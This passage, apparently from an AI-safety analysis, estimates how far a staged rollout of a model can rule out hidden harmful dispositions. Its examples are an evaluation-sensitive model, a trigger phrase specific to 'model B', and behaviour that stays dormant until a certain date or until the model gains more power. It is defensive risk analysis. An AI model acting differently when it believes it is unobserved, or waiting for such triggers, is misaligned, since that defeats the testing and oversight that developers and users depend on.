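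Collecting this evidence can harm someone, because any failures occur in real use. If the model has the evaluation-sensitive disposition, the first 1,000 conversations would include about 10 incidents, while releasing the model to everyone at once would cause about 10,000 on the first day. Risking 10 incidents to avoid 10,000 is reasonable if each does limited damage that the developer can put right.

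The benefit shrinks quickly if the developer overlooks incidents. If the developer notices only one in ten, 1,000 conversations with no reported incident leave an expected rate of about 160 per million, compared with 5.7 if the developer notices all of them. Early users may also differ from later ones. A company's own staff, for instance, may never type model B's phrase. A disposition that depends on a date, or on the model having more power than a trial gives it, would stay inactive throughout the trial.

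The last rows of the table also depend on the assumption that any surviving disposition acts in at least 1 in 100,000 real conversations. A developer who can't defend that assumption can use the two-point worst case instead, which favors gradual growth. Starting from a 50% probability of absence, a clean record guarantees an 82.8% chance that the next stage is clean if each stage is as long as all earlier use combined. If the next stage is ten times as long as all earlier use, the guaranteed chance is 59.6%.

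It takes 20 doublings to go from 1,000 uses to a billion. Multiplying the worst-case 82.8% chance of a clean doubling across all 20 gives about a 2% chance that every one is clean. That is far too pessimistic, because each doubling has a different worst-case failure rate, and a single disposition can't have all of them. Applying the method once to the whole period gives a minimum chance of about 50%.

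Staged release works best for harms that are frequent and reversible, because the developer can learn from the first few incidents and stop the rollout. It offers little protection against a disposition whose first visible effect would be a catastrophe. For that case, the developer has to limit in advance what the model can do, for example by withholding access to critical systems.
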